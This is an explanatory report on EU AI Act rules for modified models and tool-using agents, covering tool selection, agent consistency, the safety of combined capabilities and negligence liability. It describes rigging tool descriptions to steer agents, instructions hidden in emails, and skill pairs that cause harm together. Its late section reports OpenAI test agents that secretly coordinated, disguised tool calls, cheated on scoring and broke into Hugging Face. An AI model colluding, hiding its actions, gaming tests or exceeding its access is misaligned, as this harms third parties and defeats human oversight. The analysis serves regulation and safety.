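However, a broad assessment has disadvantages for the provider. If the provider foresees in its assessment that customers will adjust the scoring weights, a customer who does so has not made a substantial modification and does not become the provider. The original provider keeps its duties for the adjusted system. A company worried about its customers' changes may therefore prefer a narrow assessment, while one that mainly wants to update its own product quickly may prefer a broad one. A broad assessment should also take more work, since the provider ought to show that the system will stay compliant under every change it describes. The amount of work depends on how much evidence the authorities demand, which the promised guidelines could settle.

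Small updates can also add up to a large change, even if none looks substantial by itself. CERRE suggests that the authorities could periodically check whether a series of updates has become substantial as a whole. Otherwise, it favours leaving routine updates alone so that providers are not afraid to improve their products. Companies like Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com, which were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series of papers, would benefit from this approach. But the argument still has some merit, because a provider that must pay for a new assessment may put off fixing a fault.

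### A planned update with unplanned effects

Even a precise and honest plan can miss a danger that arises outside the system it covers. CERRE illustrates this with an invented hospital that uses four high-risk systems from different vendors. Each has passed its own conformity assessment, and each works acceptably alone:

- **System A** estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications within 30 days of an operation.
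- **System B** suggests how much anaesthetic to give during the operation, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- **System C** monitors patients on the ward afterwards. It raises the alarm sooner for those in A's high-risk class, and later for those in the low-risk class, so that nurses do not have to respond to too many false alarms.
- **System D** helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly on the basis of C's estimate of how likely a patient is to get worse.

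The vendor of A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update follows a change control plan the vendor declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But a given score from A now refers to a different group of patients than before. B and C may receive inputs outside the range their vendors validated them for, and C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

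An update that makes A more accurate could still do harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A puts anyone with a risk above 10% in the high-risk class. The old version overestimated an 80-year-old patient's risk at 12%. The new version correctly estimates it at 8%, which moves her to the low-risk class. C's vendor had tested the looser alarm setting on patients whom the old version of A rated as low-risk, and few of them were that old. If elderly patients show fainter warning signs, C may now raise the alarm too late, and D, which relies on C's estimate, may suggest sending her home too early.

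A's vendor foresaw the change and described it correctly, but the Act's definition applies to one system at a time. The change has not harmed A's compliance, and nobody has modified B, C or D. CERRE leaves open how the definition should apply to such a chain and which company should be responsible.

Better forecasting by A's vendor would not have been enough, because the vendor may not know which other systems a hospital has connected to A. The hospital knows the connections but may not know the range of inputs for which each vendor validated its system. If the vendors of B and C had stated those ranges, and A's vendor had announced how its scores would shift, the hospital could have checked the new scores against the ranges before installing the update.

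## How agents choose tools, and why testing each tool is not enough

In CERRE's hypothetical hospital, four systems that had each passed an assessment could still harm a patient when working together. The hospital had set the connections between them in advance, so someone could have mapped them before installing the update. An agent, by contrast, makes its own connections, which may differ from one patient to the next.

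### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a doctor asks the hospital supplier's agent to arrange a discharge. The scaffolding gives the model a list of tools. Each has a name, a description in ordinary language and a *schema*, which sets out the inputs that the tool accepts. Many developers publish their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside software. The agent then works in a loop, and at every step something can differ from what the supplier tested:

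1. The model reads the request and the list of tools. The list may include a tool that did not exist during testing, or an old tool with a new description.
2. It picks a tool, such as one that looks up blood results. It may pick a different one from last time even if nothing on the list has changed, because language models usually generate text partly at random.
3. It fills in the inputs, such as the patient's number and a range of dates. One run might ask for two days of results and another for a week.
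4. The scaffolding sends the call, and the tool's software runs. The company that operates the tool may have changed this software without changing the name or the description.
5. The model reads the result, which may be an error message, an empty list or something else that nobody expected. It then picks another tool or writes its final answer.

Each tool result becomes part of the input for the agent's next choice, so a small early difference can change the rest of the run.

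Neither the supplier nor the model can see the fourth step. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) point out in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* that a model chooses between tools by their names, descriptions and schemas, and never sees the software itself. A tool's name is a poor guide to the inputs it needs. Among the 367,174 MCP tools whose details they analysed, 169 were named "send_email", and these used 78 different sets of inputs.

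### How much the wording of a description matters

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models a choice between two tools that did the same thing. They edited only one tool's description and showed each pair in both orders. When they added a sentence claiming that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and that models should call it whenever possible, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited tool in 78.3% of test cases and the unedited one in 10.5%. Just stating that the tool was "actively maintained" got it used more than four times as often as the unedited one, and combining several edits got it used more than eleven times as often.

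The order in which tools were listed also affected which one the model used. When two tools had identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

However, these edits barely affected whether GPT-4.1 did the job correctly. It succeeded in 81.0% of cases with identical descriptions and 78.9% with the boastful one. The rewording changed which tool it chose, which may not matter for a weather forecast. But a hospital might care a lot about which of two equally good email services receives its discharge letters, since one might store them in another country.

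Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment in August and September 2026 with five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found that small changes to the schema had larger and more consistent effects than changes to names or descriptions. In one test, two email tools differed only in the name of the recipient field. When the field was named "to" in the first tool and "recipient_id" in the second, the models chose the second tool 1% to 10% of the time. When the second tool's field was named "receiver", they chose it 35% to 51% of the time, which is close to chance.

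The models may have chosen sensibly, because "recipient_id" suggests an identification number rather than an email address. Also, when the request included a person to copy in and only one tool could do that, all five models picked that tool, even when it came second. The large swings therefore occurred between tools that could all do the job. Li and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning or set it to a minimum, and a model that reasons for longer might choose more consistently.

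A supplier can foresee from this that rewording a tool's description may change how often its agent uses the tool, but not when another company will reword the description of a competing tool.

### Whether an agent does the same thing twice

Two runs of an agent may differ even if every tool stays the same. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models from 2024 and 2025 ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting. The ten simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model.

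To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted how many tool calls one would have to add, remove or replace to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1. If one run makes three calls and another leaves out the second, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The average similarity was 0.87. The inputs to the calls varied more, with an average overlap of 0.69, and vague requests made them vary further. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time.

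Models failed more often when their choice of tools varied between runs of the same task. When a model's tool sequences for a task were at least 0.90 similar, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when the sequences were less similar. Variation in the inputs did not predict failure, since much of it was harmless, such as writing "alice" instead of "Alice".

Consistency does not guarantee a correct result, though. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs of four models, which on average used between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions for the same task. It also reports that consistent behaviour usually accompanied correct answers, but not on hard tasks. Of 61 cases where a model behaved consistently on a hard task, 52 were scored as wrong.

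A hospital would want to know how often its agent succeeds every time. Developers often report an easier measure, whether the agent succeeds at least once in several attempts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) defines both. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then over *k* attempts:

- the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*;
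- the chance of succeeding every time is *p*^*k*.

If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each independent run, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs but only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar gap in a real agent, which passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 of them every time.

The overall success rate can stay the same while individual results change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini attempted 278 computer tasks twice and passed 52.5% of them both times. But 17.3% of the tasks, or about 48, had a different result the second time, with equal numbers changing from pass to fail and from fail to pass. Using the first run to predict the second would have given the correct overall rate but the wrong result for each of those tasks.

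The newest models can be much more consistent from run to run. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest public models, on 50 computer tasks. The model got full marks on 40 tasks in every run, on five tasks in only some runs, and on the other five in none. Narrow tasks also make results more consistent. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 extracted information from technical datasheets and passed all 25 checks in every repeat.

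In the broadest study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. They turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allowed this, but the results still varied between runs. They attribute the variation to technical details, such as how many other requests a server is handling at the time.

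Outcome consistency on a task was calculated as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times in five scores 0.04. Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. The agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but to take them in a different order.

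Over two years of new models, agents' overall reliability improved moderately in a simulated airline's customer service, where they have a fixed set of tools, but barely improved on tasks that involve searching the open web. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the structured setting may make consistent behaviour easier, though the two sets of tasks differ in other ways. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it a consistency score of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on the web tasks. This score also takes account of the agent's actions and costs. A high score may also reflect consistent failure. In the team's ranking for the web tasks, *Consistency on GAIA*, the three most consistent agents solved only 20% to 35% of the tasks.

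Rabanser and colleagues also tested models with tools that failed at random, and with renamed fields and changed date formats. Most models performed well in both cases. But the team did not test what happens when a company releases a new version of the service behind a tool, so the fourth step of the loop remains the least studied.

These measurements do not support the strongest claims about how unpredictable agents are. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) calls all of an agent's intermediate actions "inherently unforeseeable by the original developer", but an agent whose sequences of tools are 87% alike is at least partly predictable. However, a similarity score treats all departures alike, whether the agent checks a calendar twice or emails the wrong patient. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, most failures of agents are benign but some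 are catastrophic.

### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

Even if a supplier could remove all this variation, so that its agent always did the same thing with the same tools, it could not show that the agent was safe by testing the tools one at a time. Spera (2026) proves this in *Safety is Non-Compositional*.

The proof treats an agent as a set of capabilities, together with rules of the form "an agent that has all of these can also obtain that". Applying the rules until they add nothing new gives the *closure*, which is everything the agent can reach. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing on a list of forbidden capabilities.

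The smallest case has three capabilities, *A*, *B* and *C*, of which only *C* is forbidden. The one rule is that an agent with both *A* and *B* can obtain *C*.

- An agent with only *A* cannot use the rule, because it lacks *B*. Its closure is {*A*}, so it is safe.
- An agent with only *B* cannot use the rule either. Its closure is {*B*}, so it is also safe.
- If the two agents work together, they have both *A* and *B*. The rule applies, the closure is {*A*, *B*, *C*}, and the pair is unsafe.

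This one example proves that two safe sets can form an unsafe one. The same reasoning applies when one agent has two tools. *A* might be reading patient records and *B* sending messages outside the hospital. Testing each tool alone will reveal no leak, because the records tool cannot send anything and the messaging tool has no records to send. An agent with both tools can send patient data to strangers.

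The result holds only if some rules need more than one capability. If every rule needed just one, the pair could reach only what one member or the other could already reach alone, and separate tests would be enough. Spera therefore examined 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public datasets and found that 42.6% involved at least one step that needed several capabilities together. Most such steps are ordinary. In Spera's example of a travel agent, booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check.

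Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is modest and that security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of permissions for decades. The theorem shows that safe parts can form unsafe combinations, but not how common those combinations are.

### How quickly the combinations multiply

*Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to count what separate tests miss. The paper studies *skills*, packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a type of task, often from a public marketplace. It describes what a skill can do as the set of all sequences of its capabilities that use each capability at most once.

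Take a skill with three capabilities. It has 3 arrangements of one capability, 3 × 2 = 6 of two, and 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 of three, which makes 15. A second skill with three different capabilities also has 15. An agent that loads both has six capabilities to arrange:

| Capabilities used | Arrangements |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 120 |
| 4 | 360 |
| 5 | 720 |
| 6 | 720 |
| Total | 1,956 |

Separate tests of the two skills could have covered at most 30 of these, 15 for each skill. The other 1,926, or 98.5%, combine capabilities from both skills, so they are possible only when an agent has both. With four such skills, the total rises to about 1.3 billion. That is still an undercount in one respect, because a real agent may use the same capability several times.

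Zhou and colleagues then tested whether such mixtures cause harm in practice. They searched 4,000 public skills for pairs of unmodified skills that might together produce one of eight kinds of harm. Three automatic security scanners each passed about 98% of the skills in these pairs. The team gave the agent only ordinary instructions, and the harm occurred in 17.0% of cases, compared with 3.1% for pairs picked at random.

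The first figure comes from a deliberate search for harmful combinations, so the second is a better guide to what happens by accident. The second figure is low, but the number of pairs grows quickly as an agent gains skills. An agent with twenty skills has 190 pairs, and about six of them could cause a given kind of harm if the rate were 3.1%. One experiment cannot establish that this rate holds for other agents or marketplaces.

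### What a closed catalogue makes it possible to calculate

The count of 1,926 overstates the problem, because most arrangements are harmless and many are pointless, such as sending a letter before writing it. More importantly, a supplier that has a closed catalogue and knows all the rules can calculate the closure instead of testing the arrangements one by one.

Suppose the discharge agent starts with two capabilities, reading patient records and looking up family doctors' addresses, and that three rules apply:

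1. An agent that can read records can draft a letter.
2. An agent that has a draft and an address can deliver the letter to the family doctor.
3. An agent that has a draft and access to outside websites can publish patient data. This is forbidden.

In the first round of the calculation, the agent gains the ability to draft a letter. In the second, it gains the ability to deliver one. The third round adds nothing, because no tool in the catalogue gives access to outside websites, so the calculation ends. The supplier then knows that no sequence of calls, however long, can lead the agent to publish patient data.

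Spera's algorithm does this quickly. With *n* capabilities and *m* rules that each require at most *k* capabilities, the work grows in proportion to *n* + *mk*. For 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules that require up to four capabilities each, the algorithm takes about 21,000 simple steps, which a laptop can do in well under a second. A finding that a catalogue is safe also holds for any smaller selection of tools from it, because removing a capability can never make a safe set unsafe.

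Adding a rule later is also easy. The supplier checks whether the agent can already reach everything the new rule requires. If not, the closure stays the same for now. If so, the supplier adds the rule's result to the closure, continues the calculation from there and checks again for anything forbidden.

This is prediction by bound, and many useful agents would fail the check. A discharge agent has to read records and send letters, so if its email tool accepts any address, it can send those records to anyone. The supplier would have to replace that tool with a narrower one, such as one that only writes to doctors in an official directory. The bound also covers only actions that somebody thought to forbid, so it does not rule out a letter that omits a patient's allergy.

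### Where the calculation breaks down

The calculation assumes that the supplier has complete lists of the agent's capabilities and of the rules. An open catalogue undermines the first assumption because new tools can be added at any time. The supplier's software could still repeat the calculation before the agent uses a new tool, as long as the tool's description is complete.

Suppose the new tool translates letters for patients by sending the text to an outside website. If the tool's description mentions only translation, the supplier will add "translate a letter" to its list of capabilities and leave out "access to outside websites". The third rule will then not apply, and the calculation will wrongly show that the agent is safe.

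A closed catalogue can fail in the same way if the company behind an old tool starts sending its text to an outside website. So besides fixing the list of names, the supplier must either fix the version of the software behind each name or get the tool's operator to announce changes in advance.

The second assumption is harder to meet because someone has to work out what each new tool makes possible in combination with all the others. Software might learn the rules from records of what agents have done, but Spera leaves this as an open problem. These records would also tend to reveal a dangerous combination only after an agent had used it.

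An agent that writes and runs its own tools violates both assumptions, because it may gain a capability that nobody has listed. The supplier could add a rule that an agent able to run code can do anything a program can do, but the closure would then contain almost everything and the agent would always fail the check. Inspecting each program before it runs would catch some problems, but by Rice's theorem no inspection method can be right about every program.

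The supplier can instead limit what the agent's programs can reach. Programs that run on a separate machine with no patient records and no network connection cannot leak patient data, whatever code the agent writes. But a discharge agent needs the records and has to send the letter, so the supplier could not run the whole job on such a machine.

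## Whether tool use is harder to foresee than planned changes

Agents that can pick up new tools while they are running also pose a problem for the law. Lloyd Jones, in *Agentic Tool Sovereignty* (2025), an essay on the European Law Blog, argues that the EU's AI Act cannot cope with them. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers cannot foresee the risks even of deliberate, documented modifications.
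2. An agent's choice among tools that nobody knew about in advance is less foreseeable than a modification of that sort.
3. Developers therefore cannot foresee the risks of the agent's choice. Asking whether it was "foreseen or planned", as the Act's definition of substantial modification requires, has no answer.

Donnelly agrees with part of this in *The EU AI Act bends for agentic AI. It need not break*, an article for a company that sells AI governance software, and describes a dilemma. If every call to a new outside service counts as a substantial modification, the provider must keep repeating its conformity assessment, which Donnelly calls "plainly absurd". If no such call counts, real changes in risk fall outside the rules.

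### Strangers' changes and documented changes

Jones cites Williams and colleagues to support a claim about documented modifications, but their sentence concerns all the modifications that other parties might make to a model. A developer that cannot foresee what thousands of other people will do may still know a good deal about an update it has planned, described and tested itself.

The fine-tuning experiments support Jones's claim better, because forecasters who had the whole dataset still missed many side effects. But a provider can test a documented change before releasing it, so it doesn't have to rely on a forecast.

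The correction greatly weakens Jones's argument, which has the same form as saying that someone who cannot lift 50 kilograms cannot lift 60. If developers cannot foresee all modifications by strangers, it follows at most that they cannot foresee all tool calls. That is true, but they may still easily foresee a particular call, and the Act does not require anyone to foresee them all.

The conclusion about "foreseen or planned" has a separate problem. If nobody foresaw a tool call, the answer to that question is no. Under the Act's definition, the change must also affect compliance or alter the system's purpose. A recruitment agent that calls an unfamiliar currency converter would probably not meet this condition, while one that sends applicants to an unfamiliar personality test might. Donnelly's dilemma disappears if the definition can cover some calls and not others. Somebody still has to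 work out which calls it covers, though, and an agent may make dozens before anyone checks.

### Six points of comparison

How foreseeable a tool call is depends on the comparison. The table compares it with a stranger's fine-tune of an open-weight model and with a provider's planned update.

| | Stranger's fine-tune | Planned update | Agent's tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The stranger | The provider | The model, within limits set by whoever runs the scaffolding |
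| When? | Any time after release | Usually weeks or months before users get it | While the agent is working, often within seconds |
| Did the option exist at the assessment? | The data and the technique may not have | Yes, and the assessment describes it | Yes in a closed catalogue, perhaps not in an open one |
| Who can see it? | Often only the stranger | The provider, and authorities that inspect its documents | Whoever runs the scaffolding; each tool's operator sees its own part |
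| Who can stop it? | Only the stranger | The provider | Whoever runs the scaffolding, if a check comes before the call |
| Can anyone undo it? | The stranger can, but nobody can recall published copies | The provider can usually restore the old version | It depends on the action |

A tool call is harder to foresee than a planned update, mainly because developers have so little time to test it. But it is in most respects easier to foresee and control than a stranger's fine-tune. Jones's argument needs one kind of modification that developers cannot foresee and that is still more foreseeable than a tool call. Planned updates don't qualify because developers can foresee them, and strangers' fine-tunes don't qualify because they are in most respects harder to foresee than tool calls.

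The first row counts most heavily against Jones. Unlike the strangers who download a model, the model that picks the tools is trained by its developer, which can measure those choices before release. But training may also teach a model to evade oversight, even when its instructions forbid it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that a model learns from text in which people dodge supervision, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a goal, may reward it for doing the same.

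The paper therefore recommends limits outside the model. An agent that summarises emails needs to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything. If its connection to the mail server is read-only, no instruction hidden in an email can make it send mail, so the supplier does not have to predict what the model will try to do.

Visibility is split among more parties than the table suggests. Donnelly counts at least four parties to an agent's work: the company that trained the model, the company that wrote the agent software, the organisation that uses it, and the companies behind the tools, which often do not know that an agent is calling them. *AI Agents Across the Atlantic*, a Stanford working paper, also finds that calling tools at runtime makes chains of actions harder to see. The party that runs the scaffolding can still record every call, but it should not rely on the model's written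 reasoning to explain those calls. *Spotlight on agentic AI*, a guide from the law firm Bristows, notes that this reasoning may not reflect what drove the behaviour.

Some calls also cannot be reversed, such as one that sends a discharge letter. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, object that the Act's stop-button requirement treats halting as simple, although an agent partway through a set of orders or payments may have no safe state to return to. They report that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment, which led to a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service.

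Bristows expects that if a person has to approve every step, busy teams will approve requests without properly checking them. It prefers to let routine actions run and log them, send more significant ones to a named approver, and block the most serious or require sign-off. *AI Agents Under EU Law* adds that the software should pause only the steps that depend on the one awaiting approval, so the hospital's agent could book a follow-up appointment while a doctor was still checking the letter. Requiring approval restores some of the testing time that a planned update has, but it gives up some of the speed that makes agents attractive.

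### When an agent's own behaviour counts as a change

*AI Agents Under EU Law* offers a reading of the Act that competes with Jones's. It distinguishes three ways in which an agent's behaviour may vary after release:

- The agent picks tools from a documented catalogue, retrieves documents or adapts to what it has read in the current session. This is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested, documented and risk-assessed it.
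- The agent keeps learning, for example by fine-tuning itself on conversations with users. This may be a substantial modification if the conformity assessment did not cover it.
- The agent drifts. It finds new ways to use its tools, builds up memories that gradually change what it does, or develops ways around oversight. If the provider cannot detect and describe the drift, it cannot show that the system still complies.

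On this reading, a provider can foresee a tool call by foreseeing the range of choices the agent might make. It has to assess the risks across that range, but it doesn't need to know which tool the agent will pick for which patient. This is much closer to how engineers assess other products, such as lifts, whose makers don't predict who will press which button.

However, a documented catalogue is not enough, because the paper counts it as drift when an agent combines available tools to do something beyond its documented uses. Providers could not list every sequence of tool calls, so they would have to describe the permitted uses in general terms or calculate what the tools can achieve together, as Spera's method does.

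The provider also has to tell drift from chance. Suppose that during the assessment the discharge agent emailed a patient's relatives in 4% of runs. If it does so in five of the next 50 runs, the observed rate is 10%, but chance alone would produce a count that high about one time in twenty. If it does so in 100 of the next 1,000 runs, something has almost certainly changed, though it may be the patients rather than the agent. A count like this would not reveal a dangerous action that happens once in 10,000 runs.

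Bristows points out that all three kinds of behaviour may look identical from outside. *AI Agents Under EU Law* therefore recommends that providers save regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and permissions, so they can replay a run and see what differed. Software would compare the agent's behaviour with the assessed baseline and flag anything past a set threshold, and a written procedure would determine whether the change was substantial. The thresholds still require judgement, because a large statistical change may be harmless.

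The paper's strongest claim is that providers cannot currently sell high-risk agents with untraceable drift in the EU. The paper appeared in April 2026, before the EU postponed the high-risk requirements, so the claim now describes what providers will have to show once those requirements apply. No regulator has yet confirmed it. In April the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Act covers agents mainly as general-purpose AI systems, while the Commission's AI Office was still assessing the new risks (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*).

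### A recruitment agent in Paris, twice

Jones illustrates the argument with a recruitment agent in Paris that calls outside services as it works. The details below are invented to show how much depends on the catalogue.

Suppose first that the tool catalogue is closed. An agent shortlists applicants for an accounting job with five tools: a CV reader, an online skills test, a database of typical salaries, a calendar and an email account. It skips the test for an applicant whose CV lists the right software and sends it to another whose CV does not. The provider could not have predicted either choice, but it foresaw that the agent would test only some applicants, and it used 500 invented applications to check that men and women with the same skills were equally likely to be tested. Under the reading in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, neither choice is a modification.

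The same agent could still go wrong while using only tools that the provider assessed, if it uses them in ways the provider did not assess. The provider included the salary database for drafting job offers, but the agent might also consult it when shortlisting applicants. If it treats a well-paid last job as a sign of skill, it may favour applicants who are no more skilled than others but had employers who paid more. The provider could prevent this by blocking access to the database until a person has approved the shortlist.

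Now suppose the agent gets its tools from an open registry. In March, a company outside the EU adds a personality test, claiming it can identify successful accountants. The agent finds the test and sends it the applicants' answers, so their personal data leave the EU. The test turns out to give autistic applicants lower scores.

Whether the provider foresaw this call depends on how strictly "foreseen" is read. The provider's assessment might say that the agent may use any testing service in the registry, which would loosely cover the new one. But the provider could not have tested a service that did not exist, so it would fail the conditions in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. On a stricter reading, the call was unforeseen and affected compliance, which would make it a substantial modification. On either reading, the agent has already ranked the applicants before anyone considers whether the call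 was foreseen.

When a person connects a new tool, they can naturally ask then whether the system needs a new assessment. CERRE includes the addition of external tools among the changes that may affect compliance. With an open registry, a tool becomes available without any decision by the provider, so there is no obvious point at which to ask.

The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of the tools the system uses. Donnelly observes that this assumes an existing relationship, which is missing when an agent finds a tool by itself. The Paris provider might therefore break the rule even if it had predicted the tool call.

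A provider could avoid most of these difficulties by controlling when tools enter the agent's catalogue. Anyone could still add a service to the registry, but it would enter the catalogue only after the provider had signed an agreement and run the same 500 applications through it. If the original assessment described this procedure and the pass marks, each addition would resemble a planned update. New tools would reach the agent later, and the provider would have to detect any changes to approved ones.

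### Purposes that nobody chose

Osmond and Jego see a deeper flaw in the Act's reliance on a fixed "intended purpose", because an agent keeps finding new paths to its objective. But an agent can take a new path without changing its purpose. The hospital's agent might look up blood results before or after checking the medicines, but it is arranging a discharge either way.

CERRE identifies a harder case, in which an agent's purpose emerges from what it does. A provider may add planning and tool use to a general-purpose assistant, and a company may connect it to its internal systems. The assistant may then take actions that serve a high-risk purpose, although nobody deployed it for that.

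For instance, a shop manager might ask an AI office assistant to find someone for the Saturday shift. The assistant has access to the inbox where job applications arrive, so it compares the applicants and invites three to an interview. This is recruitment work, but the assistant never had a conformity assessment because it was not a high-risk system.

Jones is right that the question has no answer in this case, because there was no initial assessment in which the assistant's behaviour could have been foreseen. The Act's rule for companies that give a system a new, high-risk purpose also fits badly, since the manager did not decide to give the assistant one. CERRE asks the Commission to clarify whether responsibility lies with the assistant's provider or with the organisation in which it acts. If responsibility is defined too broadly, many ordinary employers that only wanted help with their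 email would count as providers.

The upstream developer still has some duty to anticipate how its model will be used. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk must consider the models' autonomous capabilities and their use in agents. This means predicting general kinds of use, which doesn't require knowing about any particular deployment. Gardhouse and Oueslati complain that nobody has explained how far this duty extends, or which uses in agents count as "foreseeable".

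### When developers were surprised by their own agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was in a better position to foresee and control its agents than almost any customer would be. It had trained the models, ran the scaffolding, and held the records. It was using the agents to measure how well its models could hack, and most of the safeguards on its public products were reduced or absent. The agents were meant to work alone, without internet access.

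METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they looked for ways to cheat.

The first signs had appeared two months earlier. Most of the following dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the information about the June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

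| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents during a training run |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on call decide the evaluation can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident, then repairs the affected system and resumes testing |
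| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in, and by then almost ten weeks had passed since the first message. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its own systems when the two companies' teams made contact, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*. The people who led the response on 5 July did not know what their colleagues had seen in May.

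This weakens the reply to Jones that a developer can log and block its agents' calls. Some OpenAI staff saw the behaviour, but the company did not understand what it meant in time. The records were not wholly reliable either. METR found that agents had disguised some of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

The agents communicated through an internal service that OpenAI had given them for installing software, not through an unfamiliar tool from an open registry. A closed catalogue would have included that service, so restricting the agents to one would not have stopped them from finding a new use for it. The incident is a clear example of the drift that *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes.

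Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on how specific a prediction has to be. Nobody seems to have predicted an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents, and Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, titled her account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But the kind of behaviour was familiar. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had recently documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. Anthropic had also described agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, using login details it had guessed and treated as part of the exercise (Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

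OpenAI also had evidence that might have let it forecast a rising rate. It later re-examined a training run that had contributed to the main model involved, and found that unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on. This review used monitoring tools that OpenAI had improved after the incident, so the trend was harder to spot at the time.

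These were tests of hacking ability with weakened safeguards, and the main model was unusually persistent and not intended for release by OpenAI. They are weak evidence of how often an ordinary AI agent in a hospital or recruitment firm would misuse its tools. But a hospital supplier would have fewer staff to watch its agent than OpenAI had, and less access to the model.

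## Liability for harm that nobody predicted

When a modified model or an agent injures somebody, a court may have to decide who pays, even if every company involved followed the regulations. In the United States, the injured person would usually sue for negligence, which means causing harm through a lack of reasonable care. A developer might reply that nobody could have predicted what its system would do. That defence depends largely on *foreseeability*, which means whether a reasonable person in the developer's position would have anticipated the harm.

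### Duty, breach and proximate cause

US courts apply this test at three points in a negligence case, as Abungu explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026).

A judge first decides whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care. In most states this depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard accidentally caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring a woman some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have expected the guard's act to endanger her. A dissenting judge wanted a jury to decide whether the injury was too remote. States still disagree about whether judges should consider foreseeability when deciding duty. Judges in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer do, while judges in New York look closely at the facts of each case.

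If there was a duty, the jury decides whether the defendant *breached* it by considering how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was, and what precautions were available. The exact injury does not affect this decision. If two people drive home equally drunk, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers, they were equally negligent, although the damages will differ.

The jury also decides *proximate cause*, which is whether the injury was closely enough connected to the risk the defendant created. A claim can fail here because the type of injury was unforeseeable, because it happened through an unexpected chain of events, or because the victim was outside the group the defendant had put at risk.

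### How the description changes the answer

Suppose a home-care company lets an agent order and pay for supplies. One Friday, the agent reads a supplier's notice about a price change, mistakes the standing oxygen order for a duplicate, cancels it and spends the money on gloves. A patient runs out of oxygen on Sunday and suffers brain damage.

It is foreseeable that an agent with access to payments may misspend money, but the exact chain of calls that led from the notice to the gloves is not foreseeable. Abungu expects injured people to describe such risks in general terms and defendants to emphasize how improbable the particular chain was.

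However, the broadest description may not help the patient, because misspent money is a financial loss and the patient suffered a physical injury. A Connecticut court that Abungu quotes asked whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". The patient therefore needs a description between the broadest and the narrowest, for example that an agent in charge of medical supplies may leave somebody without them. The home-care company could easily have foreseen that, but the developer of a general-purpose agent may not have known that anyone would use it to buy oxygen.

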